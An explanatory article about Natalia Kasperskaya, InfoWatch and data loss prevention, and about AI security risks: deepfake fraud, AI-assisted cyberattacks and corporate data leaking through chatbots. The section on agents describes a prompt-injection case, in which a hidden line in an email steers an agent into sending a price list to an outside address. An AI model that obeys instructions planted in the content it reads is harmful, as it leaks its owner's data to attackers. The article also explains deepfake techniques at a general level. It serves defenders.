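# Natalia Kasperskaya on AI and information security: deepfakes, data leaks and cyberattacks

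## Natalia Kasperskaya, InfoWatch and the prevention of data leaks

Natalia Kasperskaya, also spelled Natalya Kaspersky in English, is a Russian software entrepreneur. She co-founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab in 1997 and is now president of InfoWatch, a Russian group that sells software against data leaks and network attacks. She has warned about three ways in which artificial intelligence makes information security harder. Criminals cheat people out of money with deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person. Employees paste company data into public AI chatbots, which send every prompt to the servers of the outside companies that run them. Attackers also use AI to prepare and carry out cyberattacks. Kasperskaya has sold security software for more than thirty years, and her company makes its money from preventing leaks.

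### Career and posts

Kasperskaya studied applied mathematics in Moscow. In 1994 she took a job in a computer shop belonging to the firm KAMI, where Eugene Kaspersky's team was developing an antivirus program called AVP. The management soon offered her a job selling it. She told Константинова in a March 2010 interview, *Информация под защитой*, that AVP was then bringing in $100 a month. In 1997 she and the developers set up Kaspersky Lab, and she ran it as chief executive until 2007.

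Kasperskaya's exit from Kaspersky Lab took several years. She chaired the board until the summer of 2011, when Eugene Kaspersky took over the post, and in February 2012 the company bought back her shares. That May, the two sides announced the sale of Kaspersky Lab's remaining stake in InfoWatch to Kasperskaya. According to Kaspersky Lab (2012), the deals left no business links between the firms. IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026) notes that people have sometimes wrongly tied her to controversies around her former company. Statements about AI by Kaspersky Lab or Eugene Kaspersky are therefore not evidence of her views.

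Outside InfoWatch, her best-documented current post is chair of the board of Domestic Software, an association of more than 300 Russian IT companies. IntelliNews gave her that title in May 2026, as did ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) in July. InfoWatch's *About Company* lists her as head of the information security working group in the state programme "Digital Economy" and as a member of the digital ministry's expert council on Russian software. InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'* reports her election to head the association's security committee. Neither page is dated, so she may since have given up any of these three roles.

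### A spam filter turned round

InfoWatch grew out of Kaspersky Lab's work on spam filters, which analyse the text of each incoming message to determine whether to let it through. By Kasperskaya's account, somebody at the company asked in 2001 why the same technology could not filter outgoing messages as well. The text analysis could stay much the same, but the filter would search for company secrets instead of advertising.

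Kasperskaya did not name the person who had the idea, and it may have come from outside. Ashmanov and Partners, a Russian firm specialising in automatic text analysis, developed the spam technology. Kaspersky Lab's *Kaspersky® Anti-Spam Protects 10 Million Mail.ru Accounts* lists a spam filter and a "confidential information filter" among Ashmanov and Partners' current projects.

A pilot project succeeded, and Kasperskaya says the product was finished in December 2003 and the company was founded later. But Kaspersky Lab's *InfoWatch* (2005) dates the company's founding to November 2003. InfoWatch launched publicly in September 2004 with 18 full-time staff, led by Eugene Preobrazhensky, a former Kaspersky Lab sales director. Within about six months, its customers included the state electricity monopoly, the pipeline operator Transneft and the mobile operator Beeline.

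In the launch announcement by InfoWatch (2004), Kasperskaya explained that the company was separate because protection against internal threats needed different positioning and marketing from protection against external ones. She also told Tech Monitor that the big firms that install corporate systems earned a margin of only 20–30% on antivirus software and did not push it, whereas leak prevention could bring them as much as 100% because it required far more consulting. The buyers also differed, since system administrators bought antivirus programs and security departments bought leak prevention.

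The young company did badly at first. By October 2007 its sales had fallen 21% and the next version of its product was a year late. Kaspersky Lab considered selling the company or hiring a crisis manager. Instead, Kasperskaya invested on condition that she received a controlling stake, as Финанс.'s *Леди бизнеса* (2011) reported. She replaced much of the team and spent six months repairing the software. By her account, the company lost no customers, gained 18 and tripled its income. But the specialist site Anti-malware.ru, quoted in the same profile, estimated that revenue fell from $7.2 million in 2008 to $5 million in 2009, during the financial crisis. InfoWatch has since become the dominant supplier in its Russian niche. IntelliNews reports that it has over 600 employees, more than 3,000 customers (many of them state bodies) and revenue of 3.9 billion roubles, or about $53 million, in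 2024.

### How data loss prevention works

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects what leaves a company's computers and flags or blocks confidential content. Kasperskaya finds "software" too narrow a term. In a conversation with Прозоровский (2012), in *Наталья Касперская*, she described a DLP project as mostly consulting, ending with an installation that usually takes one to several days.

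The consulting comes first because no program can protect secrets that nobody has identified. Kasperskaya told Cherrayil in *Data loss prevention and protection technology is vital* that more than 80% of companies do not know what information they have. She gave no source for the figure, but the problem is real. The supplier and the customer sort the company's documents into categories, partly with an automatic tool, and agree on who may send what to whom.

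Next, the installers set up monitoring wherever data can leave the company. Network monitors read outbound traffic such as e-mail, web forms and messenger chats. A file copied to a USB drive never crosses the network, so each employee's computer also runs an agent, a small program that monitors copying and printing. Both report to a central database. InfoWatch (2007) listed e-mail, internet access, the messenger ICQ, printers and removable drives as the channels its Traffic Monitor covered. When traffic is encrypted, network monitors capture only scrambled data unless the company decrypts it on its way out or the agent reads the text before encryption. In 2012 Kasperskaya still counted encrypted Skype calls and chats among the "exotic" things customers wanted to control.

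The hard part is recognising confidential content, and DLP products combine several methods for it.

Keyword matching is the oldest method of detecting leaks. InfoWatch's 2004 product relied on a bank of words and a confidentiality label on every file. Word lists are simple but crude, since many harmless e-mails have "confidential" in the footer and a secret price list may not contain the word.

Patterns work well for data with a fixed format, such as payment card numbers. Most card numbers have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit. To test a number, the program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine and adds everything up. The total for a genuine card number is divisible by ten. Only about one random 16-digit string in ten passes, so the test rejects most order and serial numbers that look like card numbers.

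Fingerprints catch copies of known documents. The program cuts a protected document into short overlapping passages and computes a hash for each, which is a number that changes if the passage changes. It then does the same to outgoing text. If many hashes match, somebody has copied the document, even if they renamed the file and deleted half of it. Someone who rewrites the text in their own words will get past this check.

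Trained classifiers can detect confidential documents that nobody has registered in advance. Developers give a statistical model examples of confidential and ordinary documents, and the model learns which features separate them. It can then flag a new confidential contract, though it also misses some confidential documents and flags some ordinary ones.

InfoWatch's own method, as Kasperskaya described it in 2012, compares documents by their vocabulary. The program represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each term. If the vector of an outgoing document is close to that of a confidential reference document, the program raises an alert or stops the message, depending on its settings.

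Any method based on vocabulary depends heavily on the language. When InfoWatch entered the German market in 2008, its text analysis failed. The prefix of a German verb can appear elsewhere in the sentence, and German writers join nouns into compounds that are not in any dictionary. Fixing this took a year. Text analysis also doesn't cover technical drawings, and Kasperskaya acknowledged that manufacturers need image recognition as well. She also said that the preparatory sorting should eliminate uncertainty and false alarms, which none of these methods seems able to do.

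In a hypothetical case, a sales manager who is about to join a competitor e-mails a client list as an attachment to a private address. The monitor holds the message and extracts the attachment's text. A pattern rule finds 400 telephone numbers, above the company's limit of 50, and the fingerprints of most rows match the client database.

Suppose the vocabulary check counts only four terms: "client", "contract", "discount" and "holiday". The reference document has counts of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the outgoing one has 3, 2, 0 and 1. A common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of counts. The program multiplies the counts pair by pair and adds the products, which gives 18 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 26. It then divides this by the product of the vectors' lengths, √56 × √14 = 28. The result is about 0.93, where 1 would mean identical proportions. A colleague's e-mail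 about summer leave, with counts of 0, 1, 0 and 5, scores about 0.1.

The program now looks up the rule for this sender and recipient. The manager may send client data to the company's auditors but not to a private mailbox, so the program has to respond. If the company has chosen only to log such events, the list leaves and someone may discover the loss weeks later. An alert reaches the security officer within minutes, but the list has still gone. Blocking the message keeps the list inside the company, but it also does the most damage when the program is wrong, since it can hold up a legitimate offer to a customer. A cautious company may therefore run a new system in logging mode for a while before letting it block anything.

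After the incident, the officer can check what else the manager sent in the preceding weeks, because InfoWatch's system archives all outgoing traffic. Kasperskaya says that such records can serve as evidence in court if the company has followed the proper procedures. The manager can still easily evade the system by photographing the screen with a phone.

### Insiders and intruders

An outside attacker has to break in with a malicious program, a stolen password or a software flaw, and most security products look for signs of the break-in. Employees already have valid passwords and permission to open the files, and antivirus software doesn't flag a person copying a document. Kasperskaya made this point in 2010 about Russia's personal data law, whose recommended safeguards included antivirus software. She told Константинова that the requirement was sensible but would do nothing about an employee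 who copies the customer database to a flash drive to earn some money on the side.

Many insider leaks involve no bad intent. An employee may pick the wrong addressee from a list, or send work home to finish in the evening. DLP software treats careless and dishonest employees alike because it examines the content and destination of the data, not the sender's motive.

Insiders' share of the problem is less clear than InfoWatch's marketing suggests. At its launch, the company cited the research firm IDC as saying that employees, knowingly or not, caused 80% of losses from information security failures. InfoWatch sold protection against insider threats, so it had an incentive to choose that number. Cherrayil reports 934 leaks of confidential information worldwide in 2012, 16% more than the year before, with personal data involved in 89.4% of them. These figures include only leaks that came to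 light and do not distinguish those caused by staff from those caused by hackers.

The two kinds of threat also overlap, since an intruder who wants data must send it out through the same channels. Kasperskaya used this argument to sell DLP as a second line of defence. She told Cherrayil that no antivirus program could detect the spy program Flame, but that a DLP system would have reported the data leaving. That is plausible if the intruder sends recognisable documents through a monitored channel, but much less so if the intruder encrypts them first. She offered no test to support the claim. She accepted that attackers can hack a DLP system too, and compared it to the front door of a house, which is better to have than not.

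A DLP maker looks first at staff largely because its product monitors them. The software runs on employees' computers and scans their messages, so year after year the company sees people sending things they should not. This gives InfoWatch knowledge of how data escapes. It also gives the company a reason to describe new technology as a staff problem, which is relevant to its warnings about employees and chatbots.

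Kasperskaya also worries about AI's effect on the economy. In November 2026 she called the speed of its spread unprecedented and a danger to whole industries, according to a TASS report cited in Lenta.ru's *В России предупредили о серьезных рисках для экономики из-за ИИ* (2026). She described two people who had used AI to make close copies of Microsoft Office and Adobe software in a day, though without all the functions, and wondered whether the software business might have to shut down altogether. But she thought it too early to speak of mass job losses, because the companies developing AI had not shown a viable business model and perhaps never would.

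## Deepfakes, phone fraud and AI-assisted attacks

On 4 June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant published a column by Kasperskaya about the dangers of AI in banking, *Уязвимая защита* ("Vulnerable Protection"). It is mainly about phone fraud. Few dated statements by her deal specifically with deepfakes or with hackers using AI. Most of the detail on both comes from InfoWatch's analysts and other companies.

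### Banks and their customers

Kasperskaya writes that Russia is probably second in the world in the development of financial services, and ahead of the United States in some areas. She also describes banks as the best-protected part of the economy, with many layers of access control and defence. Attackers still reach them through their contractors, which may be connected to a bank's systems but have much weaker security, and through their customers, who have the right to move money. Phone fraudsters ask people for personal data or tell them to transfer their savings to a "safe account", and people readily comply.

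Kasperskaya says thieves persuaded bank customers to hand over money on an unprecedented scale in 2025, which she attributes to how accessible digital services have become. Customers who once had to visit a branch and talk to a cashier can now empty their accounts by phone in minutes, while the scammer is still on the line. She adds that biometrics (identifying people by face, voice or another bodily trait) and AI bring further risks of fraud, data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. For example, a bank's AI assistant might assure a customer that a fraudulent transfer is safe. She recommends constant security control.

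Two other reports support the point about contractors. The Bank of Russia's *Overview of the Main Types of Cyber Attacks in the Financial Sector* (2025) begins its account of 2024 attacks with those that came through contractors. In *Cyberthreats to the financial sector*, the Russian security firm Positive Technologies expected supply-chain attacks and flaws in the interfaces between programs to hurt finance most in 2025 and 2026.

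At a banking forum on 23 September 2026, Kasperskaya said banks had returned 1.731 billion roubles, or 5.9% of the money that left customers' accounts in 2025 without their free consent, according to Prime's *Касперская рассказала о гигантских суммах, которые переводят мошенникам* (2026). The full amount was therefore about 29 billion roubles, a little under $400 million. Hackers took more in a single theft in February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

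Vadim Uvarov, head of information security at the Bank of Russia, insists that customers should get back all the money they lose to fraud. Kasperskaya doubted this, asking why banks should repay people who try so hard to give their money away. She mentioned a man who had done everything he could to withdraw 400 million roubles for scammers. According to RIA Novosti, Uvarov said the same day that banks' anti-fraud systems had no blind spots left. If he is right, her argument is weaker, because a bank that sees the warning signs and still lets the money go is partly to blame. Her argument is stronger when the customer insists despite the bank's warning.

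None of this requires AI. In the "safe account" scheme, the caller usually poses as a bank or police official, whose voice the victim has never heard, so the caller doesn't need to clone a voice. Deepfakes let the thief pose as someone the victim knows.

### How a deepfake fraud works

A thief may need only three to 30 seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, according to experts interviewed by the newspaper Izvestia and quoted in Prime's *Число уникальных дипфейков в России выросло в 10,7 раза* (2026). Videos on social media, voice messages and conference talks all contain that much.

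Such a short recording is enough because the cloning model has already been trained on many hours of other people's speech and needs the sample only for what is particular to this speaker. One part of the model turns the recording into a list of numbers that represents pitch, timbre and accent. Another part uses this list to turn typed text into speech in that person's voice. For a live conversation, the thief can instead use voice conversion, where he talks into a microphone and the program keeps his words and timing but replaces the sound of his voice. Face-swapping programs do much the same with video, keeping the thief's expressions and head movements but replacing his face with that of someone the victim knows.

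In Computerra's *Рассылка дипфейков как первый признак атаки на корпоративный контур* (2026), Svetlana Gazizova, who is responsible for AI security products at the Russian firm UserGate, describes how deepfake fraud targets companies. An employee with access to money or documents gets a faked call, voice message or video from a superior and sends the payment or files. Close inspection might reveal oddly moving hair or a missing shadow, but few people look closely at a message they open in a hurry at work. Gazizova thinks the risk is somewhat higher for companies with remote staff, who cannot walk into the boss's office and ask.

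In the family version, the caller poses as a relative in trouble. *How AI is Changing the Face of Fraud* (Krištofičová, 2026) gives the examples of a son in a foreign prison and a granddaughter after a car accident, and notes that AI can copy a person's characteristic turns of phrase as well as their voice. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call that Sharon Brightwell, an American, received in July 2025. Her phone displayed her daughter's number, and she heard what sounded like her daughter, stammering. A fraudster can fake the displayed number as well as the voice, so two things people normally rely on to recognise a caller can both point to the same wrong person.

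The last step is the transfer, which the bank has difficulty detecting as fraud because the customer logs in from the usual phone with the correct password and confirms the payment. Only the recipient, the amount or the haste may look unusual. The thieves typically move the money through several accounts or withdraw it as cash before the victim reaches the real relative or boss.

Some schemes don't involve a phone call. In April 2026 the online retailer Wildberries & Russ warned of videos in which fake celebrities promised bonuses for testing the site's functions and led viewers to pages that steal data, according to www1.ru's *Stars are "handing out bonuses" from Wildberries* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Fundraising Scams in Russia* (2026) records fake appeals for donations. A thief can use one such video on any number of victims, but it stays online, where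 others can find and report it.

People are poor at spotting fakes. Lyu (2025) judged in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". In a 2025 experiment, the Russian company MWS AI showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them AI-generated. More than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real ones, and 81% took one of the fakes for a genuine picture (bosfera.ru, 2026). A frightened parent on the phone, unlike a participant in a test, does not know to look for fakes.

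Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sberbank, expects AI agents to replace human scam callers next. In June 2026 he told Vesti that these agents would talk to many victims at once, in any language and with any intonation. In the same interview he promoted Sberbank's deepfake detector.

### Why nobody can replace a stolen face

People cannot replace their face or voice after a leak the way they can quickly replace a password. Faces and voices are also not secret, since most people reveal them to strangers every day and many post them online.

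When a customer registers with a biometric system, it converts a picture of their face into a template, which is a list of numbers, and compares a new picture with that template at each login. Two pictures of the same face never match exactly, so the system has to accept anything close enough. A deepfake therefore doesn't have to be exact, as a password does. Many systems also check that a live person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the customer to turn their head. A real-time face swap can reproduce this movement too, though it may do so badly.

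Engineers can limit the damage from a leaked biometric database by scrambling each template with a secret key. After a theft, they can issue new templates with a new key, which makes the stolen file useless. This does not help if the thief used a video of the person, such as one from a holiday, instead of the database.

Gazizova lists several ways to use a stolen identity inside a company. An attacker can join a confidential video conference with a colleague's face, pass a remote job interview as somebody else, or confirm a password reset with a fake voice or video. The password reset removes the advantage passwords have over biometrics, because a thief can use a copy of someone's voice, which the victim can't replace, to get a new password. Kasperskaya's warning about biometrics is sound to this extent, but it supports limits more than a ban. A bank can let customers open its app with their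 face and require additional proof, such as a code or a physical key, before a large transfer.

### Counting Russian deepfakes

The most precise Russian figures come from VisionLabs, which detected 84 unique deepfakes in 2024 and 627 in 2025. Its chief executive, Dmitry Markov, told Izvestia that the number had reached about 900 by September 2026, and that criminals use each deepfake many times, resulting in tens of thousands of attacks a year.

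It is unclear whether the 900 is a running total or covers 2026 alone. If it is a running total, VisionLabs found only about 270 new deepfakes in the first eight months of 2026, fewer than in the year before. If it covers 2026 alone, the pace has roughly doubled. Each "unique deepfake" is a distinct forgery that somebody noticed, so the figure doesn't measure the number of calls or victims. It includes disinformation as well as fraud, and Izvestia noted that several of the latest prominent cases involved regional governors. The count will probably miss a voice clone that a thief uses once, on one victim. VisionLabs has an interest in the subject because it supplies the deepfake detection for a Russian video-conferencing platform, according to CNews' *Технологии VisionLabs помогают распознавать дипфейки при видеозвонках на платформе IVA Technologies* (2026).

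Deepfakes have become cheaper to make, though how much cheaper is uncertain. Marina Pavlova, founder of a legal aid agency, said that the cost had fallen by a factor of more than 100 in two years, and Grigory Osipov, an independent investigator of cryptocurrency crime, confirmed this. Osipov said that a good fake used to cost over $500 and now costs $5 or less, as CNews' *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (2026) reported in November. These are two practitioners' estimates and may not compare fakes of equal quality.

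Kaspersky Lab (2025) announced an even larger price drop. Its researchers found advertisements on the darknet, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade, for real-time deepfakes from $50 for video and $30 for voice. Earlier offers had ranged from $300 to $20,000 a minute. In its headline, the company described the services as "400 times cheaper", a figure that comes from dividing the highest old price by the lowest new price for video. Dividing the lowest old price by the same $50 gives a factor of six. The older services also differed in that they did not work in real time.

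Even a smaller fall in the cost of a fake would change whom thieves can afford to attack. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt needs its own fake. If a fake costs $500, each success costs $50,000, so only company accountants and the rich are worth targeting. At $5 a fake, each success costs $500, and thieves can profit from stealing an ordinary pensioner's savings.

Forecasts of how many people would face these attacks have been inaccurate. In May 2025 the developer MTS AI predicted that half of Russians would face one by the end of the year, according to www1.ru's *Disappointing Forecast* (2025). Wildberries & Russ later put the share at the end of 2025 at 10%, and cited forecasts of up to 50% for 2026. MTS AI had given 10% as the level a couple of years earlier, so the numbers would mean there had been no growth. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the companies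 measured different things.

### AI in cyberattacks

A break-in goes through much the same stages with or without AI. The attackers study the target, find a way in, spread through the network, and steal or destroy data.

AI saves attackers time at each stage of an attack. A language model can read a company's website, job advertisements and staff profiles and summarise which systems it runs and who has access to them. In December 2026, Izvestia listed this kind of reconnaissance among criminals' uses of AI. To get in, attackers can have a model write a persuasive letter to each employee or search program code for flaws. Once inside, they can have it write small scripts for the machines they find and use the error messages to correct any scripts that fail. Finally, the model can search thousands of stolen files for the valuable ones.

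Unit 42, the research arm of the American firm Palo Alto Networks, examined two campaigns in Latin America in which attackers used AI. One hit a transport organisation, government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The operators relied mainly on tools already present on the victims' computers, repeatedly rewrote their scripts, and ran their own copies of NextChat, a chat interface for language models, on the machines they worked from.

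InfoWatch made AI the main theme of its attack report of October 2026. In 2025, its analysts had stressed attacks through suppliers and botnets, networks of hijacked devices that an attacker directs together. For 2026 they name four uses of AI, according to Открытые системы' *InfoWatch констатировал рост кибератак с использованием ИИ* (2026):

- Attackers have AI write their scripts.
- They use it to imitate live users. Websites try to recognise automated visitors by their regular timing and unnatural clicks, and AI can produce behaviour that looks human.
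- They build it into botnets.
- They use it to get round blocking, for instance by changing the method of attack automatically when a defence stops the first one.

The report relies on official statistics from the national computer incident centre, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor and the Bank of Russia. In July 2026 the authorities blocked almost 11,000 malicious sites and other resources aimed at banking, a record for any industry. In the second quarter the central bank registered more than 28,600 cases of social engineering, in which attackers trick people into handing over money, data or access. Phishing, the use of fake messages and sites to steal data, was falling steadily. InfoWatch attributes the decline to the blocking of fraudulent sites and phone numbers and to better anti-fraud systems in companies. It says hackers are moving to messaging apps, where they use voice deepfakes,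 fake QR codes and malware disguised as phone "cleaners".

InfoWatch's own data give reason to doubt its claim that AI and deepfakes caused the jump in social engineering. The second quarter of 2026 only came close to the record, which was set in the first quarter of 2024. VisionLabs found just 84 unique deepfakes in all of 2024, when a good one still cost hundreds of dollars. Thieves therefore reached a similar level of fraud two years earlier with hardly any deepfakes. AI may have helped them return to that level after the authorities closed other routes, but none of the quoted statistics separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

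A month earlier, InfoWatch had been more optimistic. In a study of AI in network security, which CNews reported on 24 September, its analysts concluded that defenders who use AI still hold a tactical advantage, though attackers are narrowing the gap. They also called AI in defence a condition of survival. Both conclusions suit InfoWatch's business. The study reviews worldwide trends and estimates that AI tools are involved in 16% of incidents and successful break-ins and 86% of phishing attacks. These percentages measure how often attackers use AI, which doesn't establish that defenders are ahead. Showing that would require comparing break-ins at similar companies with and without AI defences, or the time attackers need with the time defenders take to notice them.

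Andrei Yankin, head of information security at the Russian integrator Jet Infosystems, says AI has sped up almost all existing methods of attack, from phishing to the search for flaws, but he sees no new class of threat (*Сегодня мы имеем дело с кибератаками, которых ожидали только в 2027 году*, CNews interview, November 2026). The added speed matters because a security team that needs four hours to react to an alarm could catch an intruder who took two days, but not one who does the same things in an hour. Yankin therefore thinks companies will have to leave some defensive decisions to machines.

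A case that Kaspersky Lab published in November 2026 fits his view. The company found that intruders attacking educational organisations in Latin America and Africa had automated several stages with AI, starting with reconnaissance. Their key tool was CyberStrikeAI, an openly available framework, according to CNews. Kaspersky Lab presented this as the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack automated with AI. The stages were familiar, but the attackers did not have to build the automation themselves, which matters more for defenders. However, schools and universities are often easy targets, so their experience is weak evidence about a well-defended bank.

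### Checking the caller

The simplest defence against someone impersonating a boss or relative is to check the request through a second channel. An employee can hang up and call the boss on a number from the company directory, or ask in person. It has to be a new call to a known number, because the fraudster controls the first call and can fake the number displayed. To continue the deception, the fraudster would also have to control the boss's real phone.

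The experts in Izvestia recommend agreeing on a code word with relatives, using unique passwords and two-factor authentication, and limiting public access to personal photos and videos. Like a password, a code word works because it is absent from the recordings and the family can change it. Companies can get similar protection from a rule that nobody makes a payment on a spoken instruction alone, whoever gives it. Most such practical advice comes from people other than Kasperskaya, who has called for constant control. InfoWatch emphasizes blocking and corporate anti-fraud systems.

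Alarms from deepfake detectors are hard to use. Gazizova says that a detector recognises familiar kinds of fake with almost 100% accuracy, but that accuracy drops by more than half when forgers adopt a new algorithm. Even a good detector's alarms will be mostly false if fakes are rare enough. In an invented example, one call in 1,000 is fake, and the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 real calls. Only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are correct, so staff will soon start ignoring them.

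For half of its alarms to be correct, this detector would have to flag fewer than one real call in 1,000. A company can make the alarms more reliable by running the detector only on calls in which somebody asks for money, data or a password reset. If one in 20 of those calls is fake, about 71% of the alarms will be correct. The detector will still miss one fake in 20, and probably many more of a new kind, so the employee should call back even when there is no alarm.

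## Leaks of company data through chatbots

Unlike phone fraud, leaks through chatbots require no deception, because employees voluntarily send company data to an outside firm to get help with a table or a piece of code. Staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved and does not monitor is known as shadow AI.

The warning about leaks through chatbots is the hardest of the three to trace to Kasperskaya herself. Her closest dated statement is a June 2026 column in Kommersant that lists data leaks among the risks AI brings to banks. It is unclear how far she distinguishes foreign chatbots from Russian ones. InfoWatch's specialists have written about using language models inside DLP software, but the best-known Russian statistics on employees and chatbots come from other companies.

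### What happens to a pasted prompt

When a lawyer at a Russian manufacturer pastes a supply contract into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to the provider's servers. Encryption protects the contract from eavesdroppers, but the servers decrypt it so that the model can process it. From then on, the manufacturer has no control over the provider's copy. The same happens every time someone pastes a document into a public chatbot, whether Russian or foreign.

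Chatbot providers usually store chats so that users can return to them, and their terms commonly allow staff to read some chats, for instance to investigate abuse. Outsiders can rarely find out whether anyone has read a particular chat.

ChatGPT once accidentally exposed messages from users' chat histories to other users. Kaspersky Lab's researchers cited the incident among four risks of using the chatbot at work, according to Nigeria Communications Week.

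Leaks through training are more speculative. If the provider trains a later model on the contract, that model might repeat parts of it to a stranger. Kaspersky Lab called this a theoretical risk. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Välisluureamet, takes it more seriously. Its *What should we know about AI risks?* warns that an AI system may reveal what users have entered to someone who prompts it skilfully. Its example is Samsung, whose employees entered trade secrets into a chatbot in 2023. That case shows that the secrets reached the provider, but not that a competitor got them. Researchers have made language models repeat training text word for word, though a clause that appears in a single contract is much less likely to resurface than text copied across the web.

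A foreign authority could also demand the data. American providers have to obey American courts, whoever the customer is. Such demands are hard to document because a provider may not be allowed to disclose them.

In the known cases, the harm often comes from the disclosure itself. BFM.ru's *Столичного топ-менеджера уволили за разглашение тайны через нейросеть* (2026) reported in July that a Moscow engineering company dismissed its sales director for revealing trade secrets through a neural network. CyberHoot's *Cybersecurity Leader Uploads Sensitive Files to AI* (2026) describes how the interim head of a major US cybersecurity agency put contracting documents marked "For Official Use Only" into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The uploads triggered automated alerts. Even a person in charge of national cybersecurity made this mistake, which suggests that training alone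 will not prevent it.

### Agents with access to company systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks by itself. A company might give an agent access to its customer database and e-mail so that it can prepare offers. If the model runs on an outside server, its provider receives every record the agent retrieves, even if no employee pastes any data into a chat. The agent may retrieve thousands of rows to answer a question about one client.

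Attackers can also try to steer the agent, for example by sending the company an e-mail with a hidden line asking for the latest price list to be sent to a certain address. The model receives its owner's instructions and the e-mail as one stream of text, so it may also follow the attacker's line. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* discusses agents that work outside a company's existing safeguards, and an attack called CometJacking that targets the AI instead of the user. Anna Kulashova, a vice-president of Kaspersky Lab, argued in an interview with Vedomosti in November 2026 that companies cannot yet fully trust AI agents.

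A misdirected AI agent uses a valid login, as a dishonest employee would, but it can copy a database in minutes. If the agent runs in the cloud, its traffic may bypass the company's network and employees' computers, where DLP software could inspect it. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent its own account, restricting it to the records it needs and requiring a person to approve anything it sends outside the company.

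### Five Russian figures

Solar, UDV Group, Kaspersky Lab, Informzashchita and Cyberdom each published a figure on leaks of company data through chatbots between July and November 2026. The figures range from 20% to 97%, largely because they measure different things.

| Publisher | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 38% | Interactions with public AI services that contained confidential information |
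| UDV Group | 42% | Companies where staff had passed sensitive data to AI services at least once |
| Kaspersky Lab | 97% | Companies that had any trouble from unapproved AI tools, including wrong answers |
| Informzashchita | 20% | Organisations with leaks that blamed AI use at least in part |
| Cyberdom | 32% | Managers and specialists who reported that work credentials had gone to AI |

Solar's figure is the only one of the five that clearly comes from recorded traffic. The company trialled its DLP system, Solar Dozor, in large Russian organisations, and its analysts collected results from 150 of them between January and June 2026, according to Открытые системы's *Почти 40% обращений сотрудников к ИИ содержат конфиденциальные данные* (2026). They counted attempts to send data as well as typed prompts, pasted fragments and uploaded files, so some of the data may never have left the organisations.

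Source code and configuration files made up 41% of the confidential interactions, and personal, financial and similar data 30%. Intellectual property such as contracts and research results accounted for 18%. The remaining 11%, about 4% of all interactions, contained passwords, tokens or access keys. Credentials are the most dangerous data to paste because whoever finds them can log in. They are also the easiest to make harmless because the company can change them, which doesn't work for a leaked client list. Development teams accounted for 43% of the interactions that disclosed company information, and commercial staff for 26%.

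Companies that agree to a DLP trial may be more worried about leaks than others, and the 38% depends on what the rules class as confidential. The security firm Harmonic found sensitive data in only 8.5% of prompts, as reported in Tech.co's *Study*. Its data come from late 2024 and a different set of users, so the gap does not prove either firm wrong. An earlier Solar study, also based on 150 clients, found that the volume of sensitive data going to public AI services grew 30-fold in 2025, with ChatGPT receiving 46% of the confidential files and prompts (www1.ru (2026)).

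Kaspersky Lab's 97% figure also covers problems other than leaks. CNews reported that 51% had confidentiality incidents, which is the relevant figure for leaks, while 44% had errors in their work because of incorrect AI output and 43% had gaps in their security assessments.

In Informzashchita's study, 20% of the organisations that had leaks linked them at least partly to AI, CNews reported. The headline on the study was that one leak in five is connected with shadow AI, but the share of organisations can differ from the share of leaks. If five organisations have 20 leaks between them and only one of those leaks is linked to AI, that is 20% of the organisations but 5% of the leaks.

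Cyberdom, a Moscow cybersecurity centre, polled 1,310 employees who use AI at work and, separately, 490 managers and specialists in security, IT, personnel and law. CNews published an announcement saying that almost one employee in three had given AI services logins and keys. But according to SecurityLab's *Российские компании платят за киберзащиту* (2026), the figure is the 32% of managers and specialists who reported such cases. It would include a security officer who knew of a single case at a firm of 10,000 people. The employees' own figures were lower. In the previous six months, 25% had shared commercial proposals, 16% contracts and 12% client databases.

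A share of interactions cannot be compared with a share of companies. In a hypothetical company, 20 employees send 1,000 prompts in a month, and one bookkeeper pastes client contracts into four of them. That is 0.4% of interactions and 5% of employees, but the firm would count as a yes in a survey of companies. If every firm were like this one, UDV Group's question would give a result of 100% and Solar's method would give 0.4%.

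The share of interactions that contain confidential data can also be higher than the share of firms that leak it. Suppose nine firms block chatbots and a tenth sends 1,000 prompts, 380 of them with confidential data. Then 38% of interactions contain confidential data, as in Solar's study, but only 10% of firms leak any. Solar's 38% is therefore close to UDV Group's 42% only by coincidence.

Any figure that counts firms with at least one leak also rises with the size of the firms. If each prompt has a 0.4% chance of containing something confidential, a firm that sends 100 prompts has a 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 33% chance of at least one leak. At 1,000 prompts the chance is 98%. The result for large companies can therefore be close to 100% even if their staff are fairly careful.

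### A client table in a prompt

If DLP software can read prompts, it can apply the same checks to them as to e-mails. In another hypothetical case, a sales employee copies 300 rows of client names, telephone numbers and discounts into a chatbot and asks which customers are likely to leave.

A web filter first recognises the address as a public AI service and checks whether the employee may use it. If so, a program on the computer reads the text before the browser encrypts it. Solar sells one product for checking access and another for inspecting the content. Vendors seem to add support for chatbots one at a time. In November 2026, SearchInform, a Russian competitor of InfoWatch, extended its controls to messages and files sent to Yandex's Alice AI, according to CNews' *«СерчИнформ КИБ» защищает отправку сообщений и файлов в «Алиса AI»* (2026).

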